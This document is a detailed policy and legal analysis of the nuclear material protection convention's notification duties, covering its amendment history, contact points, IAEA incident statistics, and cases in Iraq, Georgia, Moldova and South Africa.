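Pressure to revise the treaty began in 1999, according to the IAEA Director General's report on the amendment (September 2005). Some states said the Convention was incomplete, and a group of senior experts recommended considering a revision to deal with unauthorised possession of nuclear material and access to nuclear facilities. That November, the Director General called an expert meeting to discuss whether a revision was needed.

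The expert meeting took until May 2001 to conclude that there was a "clear need" to strengthen physical protection internationally, partly through a "well defined" amendment. On 9 September 2001, two days before the attacks on New York and Washington, the Director General convened a second group to draft the amendment. The group held all its drafting sessions after the attacks.

The drafting group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003, under Denis Flory of France. Its final report contained possible amendments and several provisions on which the experts could not agree. In July 2004 the Director General circulated proposed amendments at the request of Austria and 24 other states. By January 2005 a majority of the parties, 55 states, had asked for a conference. Delegates from 88 states and Euratom met in Vienna from 4 to 8 July 2005 and adopted the amendment by consensus.

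The conference turned down two notable proposals:

- Paraguay wanted the treaty to cover all radioactive material and the facilities that hold it. Delegates saw value in a binding agreement on the subject but decided that the proposal went well beyond the Convention's scope. Some also pointed to work already under way elsewhere, including an IAEA code of conduct on radioactive sources. With Paraguay's change, the theft of a hospital's cobalt-60 source could have triggered the theft duty.
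- Argentina wanted to define "military forces of a State", a term used in the exclusion for military activities. The idea had broad support, but some states said the definition did not fit their laws on the specialised forces that guard nuclear material, and that it could hold up their ratification.

Argentina's case shows how a minority could block a popular proposal when the conference worked by consensus. The Convention allowed two thirds of all the parties to adopt an amendment without the rest, but a state that disliked the result could have declined to ratify it. A compulsory reporting system would probably have met the same difficulty, since it would have involved secrecy laws in many countries.

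Nothing in the Director General's report suggests that anyone proposed such a system at the conference. The report includes the conference committee's account of its disputes, none of which concerned Article 5. Compulsory reporting or outside review may have come up earlier. The Director General mentions that the experts' 2003 report contained provisions that lacked consensus, but he does not describe them. The expert reports of 2001 and 2003 are therefore the places to check whether either idea was rejected, and why.

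Under the amendment, a state "may" seek guidance from other parties or the IAEA on protecting domestic material and facilities, but nobody may impose a review on it. The amendment also widened a state's right to withhold information about criminal proceedings. That right, in Article 14(3), now covers offences involving a nuclear facility if the suspect is still in the country where the offence happened.

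### When two states have accepted different versions

Under Article 20(2), the amendment takes effect only for parties that accept it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when one state has accepted both a treaty and its amendment and another has accepted only the original, the original ordinarily governs relations between them. A party to the amended Convention must therefore apply the 1979 text in its relations with the 27 states that have not accepted the amendment.

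This makes little difference for theft, because both versions require states to tell others about it. For sabotage, it can decide whether a state has any right to be notified. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a research reactor in State A, 40 km from State B, A has accepted the amendment and B has not.

If saboteurs blow up the reactor and radioactive smoke drifts towards B, B cannot demand a notice under Article 5, because the text it shares with A contains no sabotage duties. But the amended Convention requires A to inform "States" that are likely to be affected, and that word is not limited to parties. On the plain wording, A would therefore break its promise to the other states that have accepted the amendment if it took no steps to inform B. State C, if it is one of them, could ask for consultations about A's silence even if the smoke never came near it. B could not ask for consultations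 on the basis of the sabotage duties, but it might still have a right to notice under the separate convention on nuclear accidents.

Suppose B's intelligence service hears of the plot before the attack. B has no duty under Article 5 to warn A. If the plotters also plan to steal the reactor's fuel, B must take appropriate steps to inform A of that threat, because the 1979 text covers threatened theft. B could meet this duty without mentioning the bomb, although it would be strange to warn a neighbour only about the lesser danger.

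The gap also affects what A can safely tell B. The 1979 text requires B to protect details that A sends in confidence, but it does not expressly require B to get A's consent before passing them to a third country. A could ask B to promise this separately, though there may be no time for that during a search. Strictly speaking, A is also still legally required to tell B which authority would run a recovery operation, even though the amended text requires A only to name a point of contact.

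The original Convention has 165 parties and the amended Convention has 138, counting Euratom as one party. The sabotage duties therefore apply in both directions in about 70% of possible pairs of parties. In the rest, at least one party has not accepted those duties.

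## The contact points and how a notice travels

A notice about stolen nuclear material starts when someone at a plant or laboratory finds material missing. The news then has to pass from the operator to the national regulator, usually through one or more ministries, and on to an office abroad before border guards there know what to look for. Article 5 governs only the step between governments, while the earlier steps fall under national rules, which can be far more exact.

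### From the operator to the regulator

In the United States, most civilian operators hold licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its regulations, as they stood in 2025, set several deadlines:

- 15 minutes to report an imminent or actual attack on a power reactor or certain other guarded sites
- one hour, from discovery, to report the loss, theft or attempted theft of plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium
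- 24 hours to report an accounting alarm that a plant with a large stock of weapons-usable material has failed to explain in the time allowed, or the next working day if a weekend or holiday intervenes
- 60 days to send a written report after most of the urgent calls.

The one-hour rule, in section 74.11 of the regulations, applies to anyone licensed to hold a gram or more. The operator telephones the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed day and night.

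This rule is broader than the theft duty because it also covers losses. In the earlier example of the missing 2 kg of uranium, an American operator would have had to call on Monday morning, when the stock check found the gap. The duty to tell other states probably began only on Wednesday, with the first evidence of theft. A regulator with such a rule can therefore have two days to prepare a notice before the treaty requires one.

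But the hour starts only when the operator discovers the theft. The technician in the example took the fuel on Saturday night, so he had more than a day's start before any deadline applied. How often an operator checks its stock may matter more than how quickly it must telephone afterwards. Laboratories outside the United States may also face different deadlines, because the Convention leaves reporting by operators to each state.

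### From the regulator to another government

The NRC's rules bind operators, so they set no deadline for what the government does next. Officials have to decide whether the loss is probably a theft, which other states are concerned, and what to withhold. The regulator knows the material, the police know about the suspect, and the foreign ministry knows whom to approach abroad, so each may want to consult the others before acting. Article 5's only time limit for these steps is "as soon as possible".

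A government can then send the notice through the contact point that the other state has named, its own embassy, a police channel such as Interpol, or the IAEA. The message does not have to mention Article 5. If one police force phones another about a stolen container of uranium, the call may well satisfy the theft duty even if neither officer has heard of the Convention.

The office that receives the notice still has to alert its own customs officers and police, and Article 5 sets no time limit for that either. The stolen material could easily reach the border before the officers there know about the theft.

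Contact points are less useful for warning a state outside the treaty, because Article 5(1) requires parties to make their contacts known "to each other". A party that had to warn Iran about stolen plutonium would have no contact to call under the Convention, and would have to go through an embassy, a third government or the IAEA.

### Who has named a contact

By the end of 2024, states had designated 138 points of contact and central authorities under Article 5, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*. The Convention then had 165 parties. The 138 seems to be a count of offices, and a state that follows the 1979 text might name two, a central authority and a separate point of contact. At least 27 parties, then, had not named an office through the IAEA. Some of them may have given their details directly to other parties, which Article 5(1) allows. But the IAEA planned to encourage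 parties to identify their contacts in 2025, so some probably had not done so by either route.

The amended Convention also has 138 parties, but this is a coincidence. The parties without a listed contact are not necessarily the ones that have stayed out of the amendment.

Parties have done better at naming contact points than at the treaty's other routine paperwork. Only 84 states had told the IAEA about the laws they passed to carry out the Convention, as Article 14 requires. Naming an office is easier than sending in legislation, and it commits a government to very little.

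In 2024, 45 states sent the IAEA updated contact details, one of them for the first time. The Convention also gained one party that year, so the number of parties without a listed contact probably did not fall. The other 44 updates are a good sign, because staff leave and telephone numbers change, but they also show how quickly such a list goes out of date. The published figures do not indicate how many of the remaining entries are still correct. The IAEA reports on this every year, and its 2026 review was on the agenda for a closed Board meeting in March, according to Nuclear Street's *Press Arrangements for IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, 2-6 March 2026* (2026).

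The IAEA keeps the list on its Nuclear Security Information Portal (NUSEC) (Case Lackner, 2024, *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*). The portal is not open to the public, and the IAEA approves each user. It approved 900 new users in 2024, bringing the total to more than 8,000 people from 183 states and 25 organisations. That is more states than the Convention has parties, so officials from some non-parties must have accounts. Those accounts may not let them see the contact list.

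There are good reasons to restrict access, since a public list would invite hoax calls and tell thieves which office to mislead. But the restriction also means that researchers and journalists cannot check whether a particular government has named anyone.

The list probably includes several kinds of office, because the 1979 and amended versions of the treaty call for different ones. The two versions are easy to confuse, and Case Lackner, a specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, quotes the 1979 wording as if it were the amended one.

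A state may also have several contacts for different IAEA purposes. The *Nuclear Security Review 2025* mentions points of contact for the ITDB (the IAEA's voluntary incident database), for a collection of good practices and for an online self-assessment tool. One person may do all these jobs in a small country, but in a large one the contacts may be in separate ministries. Anyone who received a message meant for another contact would then have to forward it to the right ministry.

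### The meetings in Vienna

Since 2015 the IAEA has invited the contact points to Vienna about once a year. Case Lackner says they meet to discuss how states carry out the Convention at home. A September 2024 IAEA note gave a vaguer purpose for a meeting of parties on 19 and 20 November: "to discuss matters within the scope of the CPPNM and the Amendment". A separate two-day meeting on persuading more states to join followed. In *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, a discussion paper for NTI, Neakrase (2025) expected the next meeting of contact points in September 2025.

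The known results of the meetings mostly concern planning. According to Neakrase, the November 2017 meeting called for a session to prepare the first conference on the amended Convention. That session took place in December 2018, right after that year's meeting of contact points, and many of the same people attended both. Neither author mentions a meeting that published figures on notices or an account of how parties had handled a theft.

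States usually send more junior officials to these meetings than to treaty conferences, and Case Lackner adds that the agenda includes little law or diplomacy. This may be an advantage for Article 5, because junior officials are more likely to be the ones who answer the telephone, and an official who has met a foreign colleague will probably take a strange call from them more seriously. The meetings also treat parties to the two versions of the treaty equally, which matters because the theft duty applies under both.

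The advantage has limits. The 2024 note invited each party to "designate one or more participants" but did not require any of them to work in the listed office. The meeting was in English only, and the IAEA generally did not pay for travel, though a party could apply for help with one person's costs. The states that find it hardest to send someone may also have the entries that most need checking.

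An annual meeting does not test whether the contacts can be reached at night or on a holiday. The closest thing to an exercise that the IAEA and its partners describe is the "scenario-based policy discussion", in which officials talk through an invented incident and the decisions it would require. American government departments and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one at the 2022 conference. The IAEA began hosting national and regional discussions in 2024, mainly to show governments why they should join the treaty. Neakrase lists earlier discussions at the Nuclear Security Summits and IAEA conferences, and asks for a new scenario so that delegates do not repeat an old one.

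A minister may well learn from such discussions that a neighbour needs to know, but they do not show whether the phone number on the list still works. The IAEA's review reports how many states updated their entries, but alongside that figure it does not report how many answered a test call. This suggests, but does not prove, that nobody rings the whole list regularly.

### The IAEA's emergency channel

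A government with urgent news may ignore the contact list, because the IAEA runs another system that is better suited to emergencies. That system is based on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention and the CPPNM set different terms for a warning.

| | Article 5 of the amended Convention | Early Notification Convention |
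|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft of nuclear material or a credible threat of it, and some cases of sabotage | An accident with an actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state |
| Speed | "As soon as possible" | "Forthwith" |
| Which states to tell | Depends on the duty; for theft, those that appear to be concerned | Those that are or may be physically affected |
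| Whether to tell the IAEA | Where appropriate | Always |
| Content of the message | Not specified | The nature, time and place of the accident, followed by details such as its cause, the release and the weather |
| When contacts must be available | Not specified | Continuously |

National contacts under the 1986 treaty fill in standard forms on a secure IAEA website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), where contacts in other countries can read them. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre receives messages around the clock. The IAEA tests the system through a series of exercises called ConvEx. The simplest exercises check whether national contacts receive and respond to a message, and the largest, held every few years, simulate a severe accident over many hours.

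The emergency arrangements are the obvious channel for reporting sabotage that releases radiation. The affected state would have to use them anyway, and one message could serve as notice under both treaties.

If thieves take fresh uranium fuel and nothing leaks, however, the 1986 treaty does not require a message. A state may still use the website, because the IAEA's emergency arrangements also cover incidents caused deliberately. It might choose to because the contacts are on duty, the forms prompt the sender for the facts that others need, and one message reaches many governments, which helps when nobody knows which way the thieves have gone.

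There are also reasons not to use the website. A government may want to tell one neighbour in confidence rather than every government with access to the site. Police may fear that a wide alert will reach the thieves. Emergency contacts often work in radiation protection, where a message about a missing container might wait for someone who can pass it to the border police. A direct call seems better when there is a known suspect and one likely route, but the website has clear advantages when there are no leads.

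A message on the website probably satisfies the duty to tell concerned states about a theft if those states have access to the site and the message gives them enough to act on, because Article 5 lets the informing state choose what steps to take. It would not be enough for a concerned state without access.

The choice of channels also makes it harder to find out how often states have carried out the duty. Even if every contact on the Article 5 list confirmed that it had never received a notice, governments might still have warned each other about thefts through the emergency website, police channels or embassies. The contacts' answers would be much stronger evidence that the list is unused than that governments stayed silent.

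### The 2022 conference

The parties had a formal opportunity to examine Article 5 at the first conference on the amended Convention, held in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. According to the IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022), 106 of the 129 parties to the amendment took part, including Russia and Ukraine, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion. Seventeen states that had joined only the 1979 Convention attended as observers, as did seven states, including Iran, that had joined neither version.

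Paragraph 31 of the document reaffirms the importance of stronger international co-operation on physical protection, including naming contact points and sharing information under Article 5. Paragraph 40 concludes that the amended Convention is adequate in all its parts.

The second finding does not establish that the duty to tell other states works. The document does not count notices or describe any theft in which one state told another. The parties reached their conclusion by consensus, and Case Lackner reports that most of them had shown little interest in another amendment since planning began in 2018, so "adequate" mainly meant that they did not want to reopen the text.

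According to the conference programme in the IAEA's *Side Events* (2022), Articles 5 and 6 had their own session of six talks in one morning, while the articles on protecting material and facilities had 17 talks over a whole day and an evening. Speakers from China, India, Indonesia and Russia covered their countries' co-operation with others, an American speaker covered emerging technologies, and an IAEA official spoke on "Facilitating international cooperation under the A/CPPNM". None of the six titles mentions notices, contact points or theft.

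The titles are weak evidence, since the Russian speaker or the IAEA official may have discussed real messages between states. But the session was closed to non-governmental organisations, and the IAEA's *Conference of the Parties to the Amendment to the Convention* directs parties to the restricted portal for background material. The *Outcome Document* adds little. It records that parties exchanged views or experiences on physical protection, criminal law and reporting their legislation, but on co-operation it mostly stresses the subject's importance. That may only reflect how the drafters arranged the paragraphs, but it is consistent with a session in which few governments described cases.

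### The next conference

Before the first conference ended, a majority of the parties asked for a second. Neakrase gives the planned dates as 5 to 9 April 2027.

Preparations for the 2022 conference took more than three years, partly because the pandemic delayed the conference. Much of that time went on rules of procedure and on who could attend. Neakrase suggests reusing the old rules so that governments can spend the time on substance. Her timetable has expert meetings in late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and a preparatory committee in the last quarter of 2026. She warned in August 2025 that without early instructions from the parties, the IAEA would probably hold only one preparatory meeting, on procedure and the programme.

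Two of the proposals for 2027 could produce better evidence about Article 5. Neakrase wants governments to include lessons from nuclear security incidents in their national statements. A government that did so could say whether it had sent or received a notice, and how long the notice took, without revealing how the thieves got in. The contact points are the people most likely to know whether any state has ever sent a notice, and Case Lackner suggests feeding their discussions into the conference, which had no formal link to them in 2022.

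The parties could also improve the contact list without amending the treaty. At a 1992 conference on the original Convention, they found the text adequate but asked for more work on international guidance. In 2027 they could again leave the text unchanged and ask the IAEA to call every contact once a year, publish the share that answered, and offer a standard form for reporting a theft. Finland suggested standard forms in 1977. Test calls would reveal no secrets about any plant, and the IAEA already has experience with them from its accident drills. Some governments might still object to publishing the result, since a low score would be embarrassing even if the IAEA named no one.

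## What the incident statistics show about use

No public count of Article 5 notices appears to exist. The nearest substitute is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), a collection of governments' reports about nuclear and other radioactive material that was stolen, lost, smuggled or found where it should not be. It covers more than thirty years and includes thefts of nuclear material. Because governments use it to report incidents, but not the messages they sent each other afterwards, it can help estimate how often a state had reason to send a notice, but not how often one did.

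### How the ITDB works

The IAEA's Board of Governors asked for the database in March 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. Any state may join, even one outside the IAEA, and 145 states have. At least 19 of the Convention's 164 parties have not joined. Joining does not oblige a state to report anything, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023).

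Each state that participates in the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) appoints a contact, who gathers information from police, customs, regulators and companies and sends the IAEA a form in two parts. Part 1 gives basic facts such as the date, the place, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened. The IAEA notifies the contacts in the other participating states, who can read both parts unless the reporting state has restricted Part 2. International organisations such as Interpol can read only Part 1. States outside the ITDB may send reports, and some have, but they cannot read those of other states.

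A state may give access to at most five people, including its contacts, and should not publish another state's data without that state's consent. The public gets a factsheet each year and some totals in the IAEA's annual reports.

An ITDB report is a poor way to warn a neighbour. The IAEA encourages states to report within 24 hours but acknowledges that they rarely do. It did not design the ITDB as an alert system, and it warns that reporting there does not release a state from its duties under the Convention. This guidance is not binding, and a prompt report could inform a neighbour if its contact read it. But a government that could have telephoned its neighbour and relied on a report instead would struggle to argue that it had taken "appropriate steps".

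### Grouping by intent

The IAEA sorts incidents into three groups by what the reporting state knows about the intent behind them. *Nuclear Engineering International*, a trade magazine, gives the totals for 1993 to 2025.

| Group | Intent | Examples | Incidents, 1993–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | Smuggling, an illegal sale, a scam with fake uranium | 359 |
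| II | Unknown | Missing material, a theft with no clear motive | 1,120 |
| III | No trafficking or malicious use, or none likely | A lost source, a misrouted package, a theft by someone who wanted only the van | 3,147 |

The duty to report a theft under Article 5 does not depend on what the thief intended, so Group I does not match the cases the duty covers. If someone steals a van without knowing that there is uranium fuel in the back, the theft may belong in Group III, yet the state must still inform any other state that appears to be concerned. Group I also includes cases that require no notification, such as a swindler offering harmless metal as plutonium, because no nuclear material is involved.

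The problem of unexplained losses recurs in Group II. The IAEA calls material "missing" when there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it was stolen or lost by accident, and uses "loss" for an accident. A state can later reclassify missing material as stolen. In the earlier example of 2 kg of uranium, State A could have reported the fuel as missing on Monday and changed the entry to theft on Wednesday, when the duty to tell State B began. If a state never changed the entry, a possible theft would stay in the statistics as a case of unknown intent.

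### What the totals count

By the end of 2025, the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) contained 4,626 incidents. Of these, 730 (about 16%) were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%.

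In more than 59% of the thefts during transport, nobody has recovered the material. Both Nuclear News and Nuclear Engineering International put "about 400 incidents" beside that percentage, but 400 is roughly the total number of thefts during transport (55% of 730). The number in which the material is still missing is closer to 240.

The annual figures come from a small minority of the participating states:

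| Year of report | Incidents reported | States that reported any | Total since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 168 | 31 | 4,243 |
| 2024 | 147 | 32 | 4,390 |
| 2025 | 236 | 34 | 4,626 |

The 2023 figures are from the IAEA (2024) and the 2024 figures from the IAEA (2025). In 2024, 113 of the 145 participating states reported no incidents. Some presumably had none to report, but the totals do not separate those states from the ones that had incidents and did not report them.

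The IAEA attributes the jump in 2025 to states reporting incidents from earlier years, so it does not mean that control of radioactive material suddenly got worse. The running total grows each year by exactly the number of incidents reported, so the annual figure counts reports received that year, whatever the date of the incident. The annual figures for 2006 and 2007 were also unusually high, because one state had changed its reporting practices.

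In 2000 the IAEA also widened the ITDB's scope beyond illicit trafficking to include other unauthorised activities, such as losses and the discovery of uncontrolled material. Such incidents now account for most of the growth in recorded incidents. At the end of 2018 the total was 3,497, of which 2,247 were in Group III (IAEA 2019). Over the next seven years the total rose by 1,129, and Group III accounted for 900 of the increase.

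### How much of it is nuclear material

Only nuclear material can trigger the theft duty, and the public figures rarely separate it from the cobalt, caesium and other radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. Nuclear News describes all 730 thefts as thefts "of radioactive material", which could include uranium and plutonium. The same article reports that most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine or materials analysis, but an unknown number of the others could have been nuclear material.

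According to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, states reported 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious use from 1993 to 2019. Twelve involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. These 14 cases are about 5% of the total, or roughly one every two years.

Those 14 cases probably leave out some trafficking in nuclear material. The article seems to count only highly enriched uranium, while Article 1 of the CPPNM also covers reactor fuel and natural uranium. The 14 cases are also not a count of thefts, since many trafficking cases are discovered when police seize material or catch someone trying to sell it. A seizure is still relevant, because someone must usually have taken the uranium unlawfully beforehand, perhaps in another country.

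More recent data suggest few cases. Nuclear Engineering International reports that incidents involving nuclear material continue to decline while those involving other radioactive or contaminated material have increased, but it gives no annual numbers for either.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* gives more detail for 2024, when states reported 20 thefts. The IAEA ranks radioactive sources from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5. Eighteen of the thefts involved industrial sources in Categories 4 and 5. The other two involved sources in Categories 2 and 3, which the authorities recovered. Probably none of the thefts triggered Article 5, since the IAEA describes all 20 as thefts of radioactive sources. This is not quite certain, because a few industrial sources contain plutonium and the review does not name the isotopes in the stolen ones.

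The review puts three incidents in Group I, 22 in Group II and 122 in Group III. The press release about the same year lists 21 in Group II and 123 in Group III, so the IAEA seems to have reclassified one incident between the two publications. None of the three trafficking cases in Group I involved plutonium, highly enriched uranium or an attempt to cross a border. The review does not rule out natural or low-enriched uranium.

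The ITDB's category of nuclear material includes thorium and depleted uranium, neither of which is nuclear material under Article 1 of the Convention. Even with a full breakdown by material, a researcher would have to remove those entries before counting the incidents that might trigger a notice.

### Why the total is not a count of notices

The ITDB lists 147 incidents for 2024. Of these, 122 were in Group III, most of them cases such as unauthorised disposal, misdirected shipments or the discovery of a lost source. Few of the other 25 seem to have involved nuclear material, so possibly none of the 147 was a theft that required a notice under Article 5.

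Incident counts can also understate the number of notices. Suppose State A's missing 2 kg of uranium turns out to be stolen, and the thief may be heading for State B or State C. A must inform both, but the ITDB would record one incident. It would also record one incident if police found all the fuel in the technician's garage, though A may then owe no notice. Estimating notices from incidents would require knowing how many other states appeared to be concerned each time. The minimum information required on the form that states send to the IAEA does not include that number.

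Some events that trigger the duties may never reach the ITDB. Police may tell only the courts about a case they are investigating, so the national contact may not hear of it. A credible plot to steal plutonium triggers the theft duty, but if the police stop it early, there may be no attempted theft to report. The gap is even larger for sabotage, because an attack on a reactor that leaves all its fuel in place may fall outside a database about material out of control, even if radiation is drifting towards another country.

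Article 5 notices are also more urgent than ITDB reports. A state can report an incident to the ITDB years later and still improve the statistics, but an Article 5 notice sent that late would be no use to the border police.

### Three explanations for the missing record

The record may be missing because the theft duty seldom arises, because governments send notices in confidence, or because they warn each other through channels that nobody associates with Article 5. All three explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

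| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty seldom arises | Few thefts of nuclear material, and fewer in which another state appears to be concerned | ITDB entries for nuclear material, with the circumstances of each theft |
| Governments send notices in confidence | Ministries and contact points hold notices that the public has never seen | An anonymous survey of how many notices each office has sent and received |
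| Governments use other channels | Concerned states knew of thefts, but from police, embassies or emergency staff | A check, theft by theft, of who first told each concerned state, and when |

The published numbers best support the explanation that governments rarely had a theft to report under Article 5. There were 14 trafficking cases with enriched uranium or plutonium in 27 years, and in one year all 20 reported thefts seem to have involved other material. These figures suggest that most governments would seldom have needed to send a notice. But the ITDB's public figures cover only incidents, and there are no public figures on notices sent. Reporting to the ITDB is also voluntary, which weakens the evidence, since a government that wanted to hide a theft of plutonium could leave it out of the database as well.

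An official with access to the ITDB could quickly test whether thefts that trigger the duty are rare. The database's search tool has 13 filters, including the type of incident, the material, the country and whether anyone recovered the material. A search for thefts and missing items in the categories for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched or natural uranium would give a rough upper limit on the thefts reported to the ITDB that could have triggered the duty. The IAEA could publish that number without naming a country. Someone would then have to read the individual forms to judge which cases concerned another state, because the filter for detection at a border shows only where officers found the material.

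Rarity may explain why nobody has asked for a count, but it does not fully explain why the count is missing, since the IAEA could publish a count of zero.

Confidentiality is a plausible explanation because Article 6 protects information that a state receives in confidence, and a government may not want to publicize a theft. But it explains why details are missing better than why there is no total. The ITDB contains restricted reports, and the IAEA still publishes how many there are. Contact points could likewise report only the number of notices they sent and received each year. Every notice has a sender and at least one recipient, so if the recipients together reported far more notices than the senders, the researchers would know that some offices kept poor records or misunderstood the question.

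States have other channels, but there is little evidence of how much they use them for thefts of nuclear material. These channels include embassies and the emergency website, and the IAEA encourages ITDB contacts to speak directly to their counterparts abroad when an incident has international implications. Interpol runs Geiger, a database of police information on radiological and nuclear incidents, and South America and Europe have regional groups.

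A survey of the Article 5 contact points would miss warnings sent through police or emergency channels. Researchers would therefore have to start from known thefts and ask the neighbouring states' police and emergency offices, as well as their contact points, whether they were warned.

The same inquiry could also find that some governments owed a notice and did not send one. Suppose a theft of enriched uranium plainly concerned a neighbouring state, and every office in that state's government first learned of it from the newspapers. Neither confidentiality nor the use of another channel could explain that. The failure to notify would probably be a breach, unless the state that lost the uranium had one of the excuses that Articles 5 and 6 leave open.

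## What states did after particular thefts and attacks

Unlike incident totals, individual cases can show whether one government told another about a theft or an attack, how long it took, and which channel it used. In the cases with a documented message, Iraq is the only state known to have cited Article 5, and it did so four weeks before the Convention became binding on it.

### Iraq: uranium compounds in Mosul, 2014

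Militants took control of the Iraqi city of Mosul on 9 June 2014, including a university that kept uranium compounds for teaching and research. On 8 July, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Mohamed Ali Alhakim, wrote to the Secretary-General that terrorist groups had seized the material. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 July 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2014), he gives this information "in accordance with paragraph 2 of article V" of the Convention.

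The letter lists about 39.6 kg of uranium compounds and 0.125 kg of thorium compounds. Under Article 1, the uranium is nuclear material unless it was depleted, which the letter doesn't specify, and the thorium is not. Alhakim warned that such materials could be used to make weapons of mass destruction. An IAEA spokesperson, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security lapse in Iraq* (2014), thought they were low-grade and posed no significant proliferation risk. The quantity supports the IAEA's view, because even if the whole weight were natural uranium, it would contain less than 0.3 kg of uranium-235, and someone would still have to enrich the uranium.

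Iraq had no duty under Article 5 when it sent the letter. It had deposited its accession only the day before, according to the IAEA's *Iraq Accedes to Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2014), and the Convention did not enter into force for Iraq until 6 August. But Iraq had a practical reason to cite the article early, because Article 5(2) requires parties to help "any State that so requests" to recover and protect stolen material, and does not limit that help to other parties. In the letter, Iraq asked for help in keeping terrorists from using the uranium "in Iraq or abroad".

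The letter came 29 days after the militants took the city. Iraq may not have known at once what had happened to each container, but it must have known soon that it no longer controlled the university. The theft duty also covers a credible threat of theft, so a party in Iraq's position would not have been allowed to wait for an inventory.

Iraq used a very public channel when Alhakim asked the Secretary-General to circulate its letter as a Security Council document. Any government can read such a document, including those outside the Convention. The IAEA does not seem to have received a full report. On 10 July it said it was "aware" of the letter and was seeking details, although Iraq's ambassador in Vienna had handed the accession document to its Director General in person three days earlier. The treaty lets parties choose the channel, although World Nuclear News describes Article 5 as requiring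 them to go through the IAEA.

### Georgia: a uranium seizure, 2006

In February 2006 Georgian police caught a Russian citizen trying to sell highly enriched uranium in Tbilisi. Georgia later told the IAEA that they had seized 79.5 grams, enriched to 89%.

Georgia told the United States about the uranium long before it formally reported it to the IAEA. It asked for American help, and agents from the FBI and the Energy Department took the uranium to the United States for testing, CBS News reported. A few brief press reports appeared that February, and Russia's defence minister dismissed them. Nothing more became public for nearly a year, according to *Uranium Smuggling Case*, by three non-proliferation specialists (Sokova, Potter and Chuen, 2007).

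American news organisations broke the story in late January 2007. On 25 January the IAEA's spokeswoman still expected formal notification "soon", according to Dawn's *IAEA warns of illicit material*. Georgia reported the seizure to the ITDB before the end of the month (UN News, 2007), about eleven months after it happened but only days after the press coverage began, which suggests that the coverage prompted the report.

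Georgia was not yet a party in February 2006. The Convention entered into force for Georgia on 7 October that year, according to the IAEA's status list. Treaties do not normally apply to earlier events, so the seizure alone probably created no duty. A larger stolen stock that was still for sale would be different, because it would still be a danger when Georgia joined. The IAEA's spokeswoman warned that cases like this one may point to larger undetected quantities.

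Russia was the state most obviously concerned. Bellona (2007), an environmental organisation, reported that Russia had called Georgia's announcement a provocation and that the Russian Prosecutor-General had asked Georgia for documents so that he could consider a criminal case. Bellona also cited Russian security service documents, seen by Reuters, that pointed to Novosibirsk in Siberia as a possible source of the uranium. Russian officials may therefore have known about the uranium before January 2007, but it is unclear who told them or when.

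### Moldova: a uranium seizure, 2011

On 27 June 2011 Moldovan police arrested six people in Chisinau who claimed to have 9 kg of highly enriched uranium for sale at €23 million. An undercover buyer had obtained a vial with 4.4 grams of it as uranium oxide. US Senate staff investigated the case that summer, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Non-Proliferation Partnerships in the Black Sea Region* (2011) contains one sentence on notification: "Russian authorities have received official notification of the arrests."

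This is the best-documented case of one state apparently telling another about stolen nuclear material while the Convention was in force for both. Moldova had been a party since 1998 and Russia since 1987. The case plainly concerned Russia because outside experts thought the uranium might have come from Russian sites, and Moldova was looking for the alleged ringleader, a Russian who had fled to Russia.

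But the sentence does not identify the sender or the channel, and it gives no date, so the message could have reached Moscow on the first day or almost three months later. It mentions arrests but not uranium, so the message could have been a request to find a fugitive. Such a request could still have met the theft duty if it described what the suspects were selling. The staff report does not mention Article 5.

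Moldova also wanted to find a possible buyer from a North African country that the report does not name. That country was arguably concerned too, since the uranium might have been going there, but the report does not record whether anyone told its government.

It is also unclear whether Article 5 applied to the Georgian and Moldovan seizures. The article does not cover military material, and a state that seizes enriched uranium without papers may be unable to tell where it came from. It would be sensible for that state to inform others anyway.

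The uranium from Chisinau may be linked to two earlier seizures. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reported that the packaging was identical to that of containers seized in Bulgaria in May 1999 and in Paris in July 2001. In each case the holders claimed the uranium was a sample from a larger stock. If the claim is true, someone has been selling from the same stolen stock for at least twelve years. Officials kept the link secret until the 2015 report. Bulgaria and France were both parties to the CPPNM when they made their seizures, so each may have owed a notice to any state it thought was concerned. A prompt exchange of photographs could have helped the next police force recognise the container.

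### South Africa: the break-in at Pelindaba, 2007

Armed men broke into South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear site on 8 November 2007, 22 days after the Convention entered into force for the country. The sabotage duties did not yet exist, and the sources do not report any missing nuclear material. The break-in could therefore have triggered the duty to tell other states about theft only if it counted as a credible threat of theft.

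Officials disagreed about what the men wanted. South Africa's defence minister told lawmakers that the break-in was "a clear criminal act" and a matter for the police. William Tobey, then a senior official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, was unsure of the raiders' aims but convinced that an insider had helped them, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*. An IAEA team that visited in January 2008 found no evidence that the sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat at any time. Under Article 5, a government would have had to consider informing its neighbours if it suspected that the raiders were after the site's uranium, but not if it thought the raid was a burglary.

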